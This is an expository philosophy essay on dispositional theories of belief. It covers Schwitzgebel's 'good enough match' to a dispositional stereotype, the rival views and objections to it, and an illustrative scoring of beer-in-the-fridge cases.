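# Belief as matching a dispositional stereotype, and how close a match is enough

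## What dispositional theories of belief say

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true, so beliefs include much more than religious faith or considered opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as ordinary examples that we have heads, that it is the 21st century and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People think about very few of their beliefs at any moment, and they keep their beliefs when they fall asleep. So a theory of belief has to explain what makes it true that a sleeping woman believes Lincoln was a great president. According to dispositional theories, it is true because she tends to say, do, think and feel certain things when the occasion arises. Most philosophers of mind instead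 hold that it is true because her mind contains something with that content.

### Dispositions and their display

A disposition is a tendency to enter a certain state when certain conditions hold. Salt, for example, tends to dissolve in water. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) describes dispositions with "if ... then" sentences: if a certain condition comes about, the thing will enter a certain state or stay in it, or is likely to. The condition's coming about is the trigger (for salt, contact with water), and the thing's entering the state is the manifestation (dissolving). People have dispositions too. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Carlos is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. If the car starts and Carlos stays calm all day, he still had that disposition.

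A thing can therefore have a disposition without displaying it. "Salt dissolves in water" is true of the salt in a dry cupboard, even though none of that salt is dissolving. But a disposition is still connected to its display. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner called Corina, and notes that nobody can truthfully say she runs a six-minute mile unless there are conditions in which she would actually run one. Philosophers disagree about exactly how a disposition is related to its "if ... then" sentence. Schwitzgebel uses the rule of thumb that a thing has the disposition just in case the conditional is true, and his theory does not depend on how that disagreement is resolved. The words "or is likely to" do matter, though, because claims about dispositions carry an unspoken "other things being equal". Salt dropped into saturated salt water will sit at the bottom,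 and no one concludes from this that it is insoluble.

Dispositions also explain things, but in a different way from events. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) compared two explanations of why a window broke. One is that a stone hit it, which names an event. The other is that the glass broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle, and brittleness is not a second, hidden event inside the pane. Ryle thought that philosophers since Descartes were wrong to look for hidden events behind intelligent behaviour, a picture he mocked as "the ghost in the machine". On his view, explaining what people do by what they believe is much more like mentioning the brittleness than the stone.

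### Ryle's thin ice

People can show a belief in many ways, whereas a brittle glass has more or less one way of showing that it is brittle. Ryle made this point by comparing a baker with a grocer. A baker can be baking at this moment, but nobody says that a grocer is "grocing", only that he is selling sugar or wrapping up butter. "Believe" works like "grocer" because no single activity counts as believing.

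Ryle's example is a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others so without hesitation, agrees with those who say it, objects to those who deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, dwells on possible disasters and warns other skaters. These later responses belong to the belief as much as the earlier ones. For Ryle, such different responses belong together only because a description of each must mention the thin ice, as when she shudders at it or warns others about it. He did not think there was also an inner act of believing that produced them all.

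The dispositions that make up a belief are also tendencies, whereas some other dispositions are mere capacities. Nearly anyone who can talk is able to warn a skater that the ice is thin, but someone who believes it is thin is prone to do so.

Ryle has a reputation as a behaviourist, who thinks that talk about the mind is really talk about outward behaviour. The shudders and imagined disasters in his account fit that reputation badly, and Schwitzgebel, who admits that he may be optimistic, claims him as the first, wavering advocate of a theory in which inner experience counts too. Including inner experience matters because a theory stated purely in terms of behaviour faces two old objections. The first, which goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that what people with a given belief do depends on what else they believe and want: a person who believes that it will rain takes an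 umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep rain off and would rather not get wet. Anyone who defines the belief by behaviour must either be wrong about people who like getting wet or mention other beliefs and desires, the kind of thing the definition was supposed to avoid. The second objection is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and has every reason to keep quiet.

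Later dispositionalists answered the first objection by giving up the attempt to reduce belief to behaviour. They answered the second, at least in part, by counting private responses, such as what the Muscovite says silently to himself and the disapproval he feels. But a theory that describes each belief partly in terms of other mental states gives little help to a philosopher who wants to show that the mind is wholly physical. This does not trouble Schwitzgebel, who asks the more modest question of when we can say that a person believes a particular thing. In answering it, he can freely mention the person's other beliefs.

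### The same dispositions with different insides

The main rival is representationalism, the view that believing is having a suitable internal representation that plays a certain causal role. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for reasoning. The representation must also be ready for use in the way characteristic of belief, so that she can recall it when it is relevant and act on it if she wants a beer. Philosophers metaphorically describe such a representation as being in the "belief box". Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls representationalism probably the dominant model, though he rejects it. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, thought that the representations were sentences in a "language of thought" common to the whole species.

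The two views disagree about a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rudolfo, an alien, settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but his behaviour, actual and potential, is entirely normal by human standards. Suppose we add a human colleague who has a stored inner sentence meaning that tax returns are due on April 15, as Fodor would expect, while nothing in Rudolfo corresponds to it. Both tell clients that the date is April 15, hurry the slow ones along in March, and feel the same alarm on finding an unfiled return on April 16. A dispositionalist says that Rudolfo believes returns are due on April 15, exactly as his colleague does, whereas a representationalist who takes the stored sentence to be essential has to say that only the colleague believes it.

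Perhaps nothing could behave like Rudolfo without representations much like ours. A dispositionalist can grant this. Representations would then be necessary for belief, but only because they produce the pattern of dispositions, and believing would still consist in having that pattern. The case is not decisive, however. Many people find it natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs, but a representationalist can reply that they are tacitly assuming his internal workings are like their own and might change their minds if someone opened him up.

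Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, distinguishes superficial from deep accounts of a property. Relative to some class of surface phenomena, an account is superficial if it identifies having the property with a pattern in those phenomena, and deep if it identifies it with something else that causes or underlies the pattern. Suppose some loose matter came together by chance into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a cat. It would be a cat on a superficial account based on fur, legs and the chasing of small animals, but not on a deep account that requires a certain evolutionary history. Schwitzgebel does not use "superficial" as a criticism, and he counts feelings, silent speech and transitions between thoughts as part of the surface, so his own theory is superficial without being behaviourist.

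Schwitzgebel also describes the reverse of the Rudolfo case. A 22nd-century brain scanner finds in a woman called Andi an inner sentence that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But when asked, Andi says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised when a zookeeper tells her they are six. No one is threatening her, and she isn't confused about the words. Schwitzgebel expects most people to deny that she has the belief, and surely they would. However, the case is a problem only for a crude form of representationalism. A more careful representationalist will say that a sentence with no influence on Andi's speech or reasoning is not playing the role of a belief, and so was never in the belief box. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply. He plans to find the widest gap between inner structure and dispositions that a given deep account allows, and then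 ask which of the two we would want the word "belief" to follow. He bets that we would usually choose the dispositions, but this is a prediction about each deep account taken separately, and a representationalist need not accept it.

Representationalism has the advantage in explanation. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then remembers it and tells his daughter while they are watching a video about molluscs. It is hard to describe this without saying that he stored the fact and retrieved it. Fodor added that thoughts seem to have parts that people can rearrange. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi, for example, can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We would expect this if thoughts are built like sentences. A list of dispositions provides no comparable explanation of why the two abilities go together.

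Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Something inside extraverts no doubt explains why they like parties, but it would be odd to insist that being an extravert consists in having an internal switch set to "E". Similarly, psychologists may turn out to find inner representations whenever people believe things, but he doesn't make those representations part of what believing is. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he argues more sharply that representationalists overcommit themselves about the architecture of the mind and mistake a cartoon sketch of it for the real thing. The comparison with extraversion separates the question of what belief is from the question of what produces it, which dispositionalists have to leave to psychology.

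Interpretivism, a close relative of dispositionalism, is the view that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made the view prominent, and Devin Curry has defended a version more recently. On Dennett's version, a woman who boards up her windows and stocks up on food believes that a hurricane may be coming if attributing that belief and suitable desires to her captures a pattern in her behaviour that physics or biology alone would not reveal.

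### Belief and confidence

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Many philosophers measure this firmness with a number called a credence, which runs from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. One standard way to determine someone's credence is by betting. For example, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, which makes her credence that it is open 0.75.

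Lottery cases suggest that believing something takes more than a high enough credence in it. A sensible person with one ticket in a fair draw may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person believes outright that her son is at school, though she would give that a considerably lower probability. Not everyone shares this intuition, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, their entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treat it as unsettled whether full belief and credence are two attitudes or whether one reduces to the other.

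For a dispositionalist, readiness to bet and feelings of confidence are only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Having some of these dispositions and lacking others is therefore not the same as being moderately confident. A skater whose credence that the ice is thin is 0.6 will be consistently hesitant, saying "probably" and testing the edge with her foot. Another skater might say with complete confidence that the ice is thin, then glide out to the middle without worrying. No credence between 0 and 1 describes him well. Schwitzgebel stresses that people like him can feel quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others.

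### How much of the bundle

If a belief is a bundle of many dispositions, a person can have part of it. Most skaters who think the ice is thin would warn a friend and keep near the bank. Fewer would shudder, and some never picture an accident. Hardly anyone would show every response on Ryle's list, but nobody concludes from this that hardly anyone believes the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel defines belief as a good enough match to the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. On his account, a person with all of the dispositions has the belief and a person with none of them lacks it, but nearly everyone falls somewhere in between. A representationalist can at least say that a representation is either stored or not, whereas a dispositionalist has to explain how close a match is enough.

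Which responses belong to a given belief, and whose opinion settles that? What should we say about someone who has roughly half of them? If nobody can state how much is enough, is the theory too vague to be useful? Does how much is enough depend on the purposes of whoever attributes the belief? The same questions arise for language models, computer systems trained to produce text, which give many of the verbal responses on a list like Ryle's and perhaps none of the shudders. How closely do they match the stereotype, should they have to meet the same standard as people, and how far is calling them believers a practical choice?

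## Schwitzgebel's definition of belief as a good enough match

Schwitzgebel published his full definition in 2002. On this definition, to believe that P, where P is any proposition, is nothing more than to match "the dispositional stereotype for believing that P", and to match it "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". The boldest part is "nothing more than", which means that once we have described all of a person's relevant dispositions, no further question remains about whether she really believes P.

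For Schwitzgebel, a stereotype is a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with something. Stripes and four legs are part of the stereotype of a tiger, but a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. In a dispositional stereotype, all the properties are dispositions. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe Schwitzgebel's account of belief as the old dispositionalism with a couple of tweaks: it counts experiences and thoughts as well as overt behaviour, and it loosens the requirements by speaking of stereotypes. They reject the account, but their description of it is fair.

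### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. If Joe believes this about his own fridge, he is disposed to say "There's beer in my fridge" in suitable circumstances, to look there if he wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. These dispositions are behavioural because they concern what he says and does.

Joe also tends to say the same sentence silently to himself when the subject comes up, and he would feel surprised if he opened the fridge and found no beer. Schwitzgebel calls these phenomenal dispositions, meaning dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. Joe also has cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to enter mental states that we cannot fully describe in terms of experience. For example, he tends to conclude that there is beer in the house, and he may acquire new desires or habits that make sense given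 the beer.

Some dispositions belong to more than one class. If the beer unexpectedly seems to have run out, Joe will search through the fridge anxiously, and we can't separate the behaviour from the feeling. Schwitzgebel allows that many dispositions that look purely behavioural may also be mixed, since walking to the fridge deliberately is more than moving one's legs. How we classify a disposition matters little, because he treats all the classes as equally important. In this he differs from behaviourists and from those he calls intellectualists, who count mainly what a person would say or endorse.

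### Why no single disposition decides the matter

Schwitzgebel's comparison of beliefs with character traits also helps to explain what it means to match a stereotype in some respects and to some degree. A hot-tempered man gets angry at minor provocations, is slow to cool off after a fight, and quickly feels and shows frustration when he does not get his way. Most people would still call a man hot-tempered if he shouted over a spilled drink and sulked for days but took a cancelled holiday calmly. They would hesitate if he only ever became mildly irritated, because he would match the stereotype to too small a degree, or if he lost his temper only in traffic, because he would match it in too few respects.

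Schwitzgebel's rough rule is that the more of the stereotypical dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

Different beliefs have different central dispositions. Sincere assertion is central to the belief about the beer, but Schwitzgebel also describes a man who believes that he is God's gift to women and may never say so, even to himself. If the man is an atheist, he could hardly mean it literally. He takes his attractiveness for granted, expects women to welcome his advances, and explains away or quickly forgets any rejection. Schwitzgebel regards this as a borderline case between an attitude and a personality trait, which is what we should expect if the two have the same structure.

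So no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. One of Ryle's skaters who never shudders can still believe that the ice is thin. The disposition to feel inward assent on hearing or thinking "P" might seem sufficient, but Schwitzgebel argues that it isn't, because people sometimes feel assent to sentences they don't really understand, or feel it because they are deceiving themselves. A schoolboy may agree wholeheartedly that the mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the cell with no idea what a mitochondrion is. He does seem to believe that the sentence is true, but that is a different belief from believing what it says, and he matches the stereotype for the first much better than for the second.

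### Excused and unexcused deviations

Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but offer none to a thirsty guest, or even deny having any, because he is stingy and wants to keep it. Nobody would say that his stinginess makes him believe it any less. The same is true if Joe keeps quiet because a gunman has told him to, or because the sound of his voice would set off a bomb.

Schwitzgebel handles such cases with the unspoken "other things being equal" that qualifies every claim about a disposition. We can read this phrase as a set of unstated conditions. Joe will say yes when asked whether he has beer if he hears the question, understands the language, has not decided to lie, is physically able to answer, and so on. A person deviates from the stereotype when the stated condition holds but the response does not come, as when the guest asks and Joe says nothing. If this happens because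 an unstated condition fails, or because something else compatible with having the disposition got in the way, Joe has an excuse, and the deviation does not count against his having the belief.

Suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none, although nobody is threatening him, he has understood the question and he isn't lying. This deviation is unexcused, and we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Other deviations are harder to classify. If Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks Budweiser isn't a type of beer, his ignorance only partly excuses him when he tells his guest he has no beer, and it becomes unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. Distraction and bad reasoning are also weaker excuses than being held at gunpoint or having a paralysed tongue.

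Most generalisations outside psychology have unstated conditions as well. Traffic on Los Angeles freeways slows around five o'clock on weekdays, but not on a holiday or when a freak snowstorm has made the roads impassable. Rivers wear away the outside bank at a bend, but not when they are frozen. We do not usually think such exceptions make the generalisations useless.

In his later paper on attitudes, Schwitzgebel describes dispositions as generalisations about what would happen across a range of normal conditions, and he is generous about what counts as abnormal. He writes that he might be disposed to interpret his colleagues' remarks charitably and yet fail to do so in most actual cases because, say, he is asleep or in a foul mood. Sleep seems a good excuse, and so is a foul mood that lasts an afternoon, but if the mood lasted for years, his colleagues could reasonably call him uncharitable.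 Schwitzgebel also excuses the absence of whole dispositions, not just particular failures to display one. He sees no principled difference between one broad disposition and a bundle of narrow ones, so an exception to the broad disposition may amount to the complete absence of a narrow one.

### Super-spartans and weather watchers

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, made a famous objection to logical behaviourism, which in the form he attacked holds that statements about the mind entail statements about behaviour because of what the words mean. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and bead of sweat. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but if they mention it at all, they do so in pleasant, even voices. He then supposed that after millions of years their children are born sharing these ideals, so that even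 the young never show pain in the ordinary way. Finally, he imagined people who have also given up reporting pain. If such people are even conceivable, statements about pain do not entail statements about behaviour in this way.

Putnam's point about pain also applies to belief. We can imagine people whose principles forbid them ever to mention, fetch or offer the beer they believe is in the fridge. Schwitzgebel replies that these people, like the silent Muscovite, still have private responses, such as thinking about the beer. He adds that their own strong reasons for holding back are a familiar excuse for the missing behaviour.

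Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are a harder case. In 1994 he imagined creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them in any way. Roughley explains in *Wanting and Affect* that Strawson's main target was the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act, but the example also threatens behavioural accounts of belief. Schwitzgebel replies that the weather watchers have the inner dispositions and that their incapacity excuses their lack of the behavioural ones.

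Incapacity is an odd excuse here, however. When a gunman silences Joe, we can say what Joe would do if the gunman left. It is much less clear what a weather watcher would do if it could act, since a weather watcher that could put up an umbrella would be a different kind of creature. Schwitzgebel's later paper suggests a better way to describe the case. When we say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, he writes, we may not so much excuse the dog from talking about it as agree to disregard that part of the stereotype. We could disregard behaviour in the same way for the weather watchers. On either description, the inner dispositions alone have to make it true that they believe anything, and Schwitzgebel accepts this. If they lacked those too, he says, there would be no reason to regard them as believers. (For the reverse case, where the outward and cognitive pattern is present and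 conscious experience is in doubt, he has a separate term, belief*, or "belief-star".)

A less famous part of Putnam's paper seems more threatening to Schwitzgebel's definition. After doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they said that some patients with all the symptoms did not have polio. Putnam thought pain was similar, in that it normally causes a cluster of responses but is not the cluster itself. A representationalist can say the same about belief. Adding thoughts and feelings to the cluster does not help Schwitzgebel, because a disease can have inner symptoms as well as outward ones. He needs to compare belief to a character trait instead, since a man who has raged over trifles all his life is hot-tempered whatever mechanism his brain contains. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends largely on whether belief is more like polio or a hot temper, which the super-spartan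 example does not settle.

### Looking for a rule about excuses

A rule for telling excused deviations from unexcused ones would be useful, but Schwitzgebel thinks we are unlikely to find one. He considers one candidate, which is to excuse a deviation whenever it is contained, meaning that it doesn't come with many others. When Joe keeps quiet because of the gunman, his deviation is contained. He is probably still thinking about the beer, and he would talk about it if the gunman walked away. When he sincerely denies having beer, and nothing explains the denial, we expect him to deviate in many other ways too. He will probably go to the shop when he wants a beer, and be surprised to find bottles behind the milk.

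Schwitzgebel doubts that a rule excusing exactly those deviations that leave the overall match intact adds anything of substance, since we already say that a generalisation holds "other things being equal" when we think its exceptions leave it broadly correct. The attempt to state such a rule does show that excusing a deviation involves two judgements. One is an estimate of how widely the person will depart from the stereotype, given that she has departed from it here. The other is about how much those departures matter, which depends partly on what we want to know. If a doctor is testing how well Joe's tongue works, for example, Joe's inability to pronounce "beer" is exactly what the doctor is looking for, so it excuses nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks that a practised, intuitive grasp of the subject guides such judgements better than any explicit rules could, as it does in the sciences.

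Schwitzgebel may understate the value of containment. It gives us a way to check particular excuses, which helps answer the worry that a theorist can use "other things being equal" to explain away any counterexample. Anyone who excuses Joe's silence because of the gunman has to expect Joe to talk once the gunman has gone. If Joe then keeps sincerely denying that he has any beer, the excuse was a bad one. But somebody still has to judge how much conformity to expect after an excuse no longer applies.

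A related difficulty concerns people who never meet the conditions in which a disposition would show. Curry (2022), in *Belief in Character Studies*, points out that if we describe the conditions generously enough, everyone is disposed to do everything they are capable of doing. He suggests asking whether the response would be in character. His example is Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer of Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who holds openly racist beliefs in her novel *Go Set a Watchman*. Finch has never reprimanded his daughter for dating a black man, but he would if she did, so he has that disposition. He is not disposed to use racial slurs, because he would have to become a different kind of man to do so. Curry presents this as a heuristic for clear cases, not a precise test, so it too relies on practised judgement.

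### An illustrative score

A simple formula makes it easier to see which parts of the definition are fixed and which are open. It is only an illustration and is not Schwitzgebel's; his account contains no numbers. We list the dispositions in the stereotype and give each one a weight, *w*, which is larger for the more central ones. We then give the person a figure, *d*, for how far she has each disposition, from 0 if she lacks it to 1 if she has it fully. This allows for Schwitzgebel's remark that having a disposition is not always a yes-or-no matter. We leave out any item for which the person has an excuse. The score is

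M = (sum of *w* × *d*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

where both sums cover only the items that remain. M is 1 for someone who has all of the remaining dispositions and 0 for someone who has none.

We can score stingy Joe and a woman called Nina using the invented weights in the table. Nina's flatmate told her this morning that there was beer in their fridge. She will say so if anyone asks, and she readily concludes that there is beer in the house. But when she wants a beer she sets off for the shop, and she offers her guests tea.

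| Disposition | Weight | Joe | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is beer in the fridge when someone asks | 3 | excused | 1 |
| Goes to the fridge when wanting a beer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Offers beer to a thirsty guest | 1 | excused | 0 |
| Says silently "There's beer in my fridge" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feels surprise on finding no beer there | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Concludes that there is beer in the house | 2 | 1 | 1 |

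Joe's stinginess removes two items, and he has all the others, so his score is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Nina has no excused items, and her weighted total is 3 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 6.5 out of a possible 12, so her score is about 0.54.

The definition doesn't specify the weights, and changing them changes the score. If we care most about what Nina does when she wants a beer and raise the weight of going to the fridge from 3 to 6, her score falls to 6.5 ÷ 15, or about 0.43. If we instead raise the weight of what she says by 3, her score rises to 9.5 ÷ 15, or about 0.63.

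We also have to judge which excuses to accept. Perhaps Nina is worrying about a deadline and does everything out of habit. Schwitzgebel treats distraction as only a weak excuse, but if we accept it for going to the fridge and for offering beer, her score becomes 6.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.81. If we didn't excuse Joe's stinginess, his score would drop to 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67.

Finally, the definition doesn't set a cut-off. With her original score, Nina believes that there is beer in the fridge if the cut-off is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6. We could also set two cut-offs, so that a person believes if she scores above the higher one, doesn't if she scores below the lower one, and fits neither description if she scores in between. Schwitzgebel writes that what counts as an appropriate match varies with context. In the December 2000 draft he left this to "judgment". In the published paper he changed the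 wording to "the ascriber's judgment", which raises the question of how far belief depends on the person ascribing it.

### What the score hides

A single score doesn't show which parts of the stereotype a person matches. One person might say that there is beer in the fridge, say it silently to herself and draw the right conclusions, but do and feel nothing else on the list. Another might go to the fridge, offer beer to guests and be surprised when there is none, but never say that there is beer there, even silently, or draw any conclusion from it. With the weights in the table, each scores 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, although they share no dispositions. Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between believing, such as Ellen, who is studying Spanish, and the worried mother Geraldine, have dispositions that are split in similar ways, and he would describe the split instead of averaging it out.

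The formula also treats each disposition separately, although some matter mainly in combination. Going to the fridge when one wants a beer counts for little by itself, because a person with no idea what is in the fridge may look there in hope. It counts for much more in someone who would also be surprised to find no beer there. We could give extra weight to pairs, but six dispositions form 15 pairs, and 57 combinations of two or more. Curry makes a similar point against Schwitzgebel, arguing that patterns of dispositions have properties that unstructured lists of them lack. This is a fair objection to the formula, but less clearly to the definition, which asks for a match with a stereotype and does not say that we should measure the match by addition.

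Curry mainly objects that a general stereotype cannot capture the different styles in which people hold the same belief. He tells his readers that he has put a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, in his fridge, and imagines two readers who believe him. Marie has never heard of Soylent and has gained little more than the ability to answer a question about the bottle. Patrick lives on Soylent. He salivates at the thought of Curry's fridge, knows how many grams of polyunsaturated fat are in the bottle, and pictures himself sharing a cold one with Greg, who delivers his supply. Yet Marie believes that the bottle is there just as fully as Patrick does. If the list contains only what people generally associate with the belief, it excludes Patrick's extra dispositions, and the two can have the same score. Equal scores are the right result if we want to know whether they believe it, but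 they leave out nearly everything interesting about how Patrick believes it.

One could reply that Patrick's daydreams belong to his love of Soylent and not to his belief about the fridge. Curry answers that a dispositionalist cannot cleanly separate the two, because on Schwitzgebel's own view a single disposition can belong to the stereotypes of several attitudes. Curry would therefore supplement the general stereotype with models of how particular people believe particular things. Schwitzgebel could accept this as a further use for talk of belief and still keep his definition. But he would have to withdraw his claim that there are no further facts to report once we have described a person's dispositions.

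The score also doesn't show how much of the stereotype remains after we excuse the missing dispositions. A creature that can think about the beer but, like the weather watchers, cannot act would be scored on only the last three items in the table. If it had all three, it would score 5 ÷ 5 = 1, the same as a person with the complete set. If Joe has blacked out and we excuse him from everything, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Schwitzgebel would still say that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. To get that answer from the formula, we have to score the dispositions Joe keeps while unconscious, which depend on what he would do if he were awake.

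The score also depends on how we divide up the list. If we replaced "says there is beer in the fridge when someone asks" with separate entries for telling guests, family and neighbours, each with a weight of 3, speech would count three times as much as before. Schwitzgebel notes that the elements of a stereotype may not be entirely discrete, so there may be no correct way to count them. We could also go on adding to the list indefinitely. The six items in the table are a small sample of what people would be apt to associate with the belief if they thought about it.

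## Where the stereotypes come from, and whether every belief has one

Schwitzgebel's definition requires comparing a person with the stereotype for a belief, which assumes that the belief has one. Anyone can start listing the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge. But people could believe indefinitely many other things, most of which nobody has ever thought about. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard.

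He answers that the stereotype comes from folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds that people use to explain and predict what others do. Nobody has ever linked the belief about Ed's ball with a list of responses, but as soon as someone mentions it, we can say that a person who believes it will expect a mess if the ball cracks and will wonder how Ed manages to bowl with it. So a stereotype consists of what people would associate with a belief, whether or not anyone has yet done so. In his later paper, Schwitzgebel makes the same point about "a nerdish love of squids", which we can connect at once with pictures of squids in conspicuous places and strong feelings about how squids compare with octopuses.

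By default, Schwitzgebel bases the stereotype for a belief on the associations of his well-educated English-speaking peers. For a new or local term, such as "narcissistic" when it first came into use, a smaller group may be the right one. Even within a group, people will not associate exactly the same dispositions with a belief, just as they do not agree exactly about what a typical chair is like. Schwitzgebel admits that speaking of one stereotype for each belief is a simplification. He expects people to agree about most of the central dispositions and to differ about the marginal ones.

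A stereotype can also be inaccurate. Schwitzgebel suggests that people may think of fashion models as lacking verbal wit even if, on the whole, models don't lack it. We could discover this mistake because we can tell who is a fashion model without knowing how witty they are. It is harder to see how we could discover that the stereotype for a belief, which is a list of dispositions, is badly wrong. We might find that one disposition on the list is inaccurate because most people who match the rest lack it. But if matching the list is what makes someone a believer, we could never find that the whole list describes the wrong people.

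### Recognising a tiger and being one

Moore and Botterill point out that stereotypes do not work like this for natural kinds, which are kinds, such as tigers, that nature rather than human convention marks off. Putnam, from whom Schwitzgebel adapted the tiger example, used stereotypes to explain how people identify members of such kinds. Stripes help us to recognise a tiger, but an animal is a tiger because of some underlying nature, perhaps not yet discovered, that normally causes the stripes. If stereotypes for beliefs worked this way, Joe's trips to the fridge would help us to recognise his belief, but the belief itself would be whatever inner state caused them. Schwitzgebel would then have given up his superficial account.

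Moore and Botterill don't base their argument on this, since Schwitzgebel is free to use the word "stereotype" in his own way. They also grant that hot temper, shyness and greed have dispositional stereotypes, but deny that beliefs do.

### Beer, half past six and Napoleon

Their argument starts from the familiar point that what people do because of a belief depends on what they want. They then distinguish three classes of belief by how regularly the beliefs are connected to people's desires.

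In the first class, the connection is customary. Most people want to stay dry, so most people who believe that it is raining take an umbrella or a raincoat when they go out. The belief about beer belongs here too, because many people like beer and most think they should offer their guests a drink. Moore and Botterill say that dispositionalists always take their examples from this class. Even here, they think, the stereotype comes from shared customs and tastes rather than from the content of the belief. Someone with different customs might throw out the beer in the fridge, or leave the house because they considered it contaminated by alcohol.

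Beliefs in the second class readily affect what people do, but in ways that vary from person to person. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may stay in bed if she wants a rest, or get up if she has a train to catch. She will respond differently again at an airport, on a motorway or on a battlefield. Any list of responses to this belief would be an unmanageably long series of alternatives.

The third class contains beliefs only remotely connected with everyday desires, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena or that the sun is just another star. It is hard to think of anything people typically do because they believe that Napoleon died on St Helena, except say so when asked. Moore and Botterill call an account that relies on such answers a "quiz-game" version of dispositionalism. They add that even the answer depends on a desire to be informative, since someone who knows where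 Napoleon died may reply "What's it to you?" A stereotype that consists of answering questions also could not apply to the beliefs of animals. Moore and Botterill think that the vast majority of beliefs have no stereotype.

Owens, himself a dispositionalist, had already made a similar complaint in *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (2014). His example is the belief that this week's winning lottery numbers are 4, 7, 14, 34, 35 and 40. Nearly everyone who believes this and has a ticket feels slightly deflated and throws the ticket away. The winner, about one person in fourteen million, is elated and phones her friends. On Schwitzgebel's account she seems to deviate from the stereotype, and we would have to excuse her. But her elation needs no excuse, because it is some of the best evidence we could have that she believes those are the numbers. Owens concludes that untypical dispositions sometimes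 count in favour of a belief, so it isn't enough to say that missing ones sometimes don't count against it.

### Dispositions devised on the spot

Moore and Botterill sort beliefs only by their connection with desires, which makes remote beliefs seem to involve fewer dispositions than they do. Many of the dispositions on Schwitzgebel's lists concern inference and surprise, and these depend little on desire. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will conclude that he did not die in France. She will be puzzled by a film in which he dies at Waterloo, and will suspect a mistake if a guidebook to Elba offers a tour of the room where he died. If she wants to see the place where he died, she will look up how to get to St Helena.

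We can check that such responses belong to the stereotype by imagining someone who has only the quiz answer. Suppose a contestant has memorised the sentence "Napoleon died on St Helena" but thinks that St Helena is a street in Paris. She answers the quiz question correctly, but she would also say that Napoleon died in France, and she would be surprised by the film about Waterloo only because it is set in the wrong part of Europe. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes Napoleon died on St Helena. If the quiz answer were the whole stereotype, she would match it perfectly and we would have no reason to hesitate.

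Moore and Botterill accept that beliefs are connected with feelings and inferences, but they regard these as effects of the belief, not parts of it. They may be right, but this is a different objection from saying that the stereotype contains almost nothing.

Beliefs like the one about 6.30 a.m. need a different reply, because they involve too many responses rather than too few. Schwitzgebel offers one in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), using the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. But if she wants to put off an unwelcome suitor, she may choose to wear them herself. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to wear them in such circumstances as part of what her belief consists in, though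 he could have treated it as an excused deviation from her usual refusal. No one had listed this disposition beforehand, but ordinary folk psychology lets us devise or recognise it on the spot.

Schwitzgebel can say the same about the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. Someone who believes this can be disposed both to stay in bed if she wants a rest and to get up quickly if she has a train at seven. We don't have to write out the endless list of such dispositions, just as a person who can add doesn't have to learn a list of sums. This also solves the problem of the lottery winner. Everyone who believes that those are the winning numbers is disposed to be elated if their own ticket has them, and she is the one person whose ticket does.

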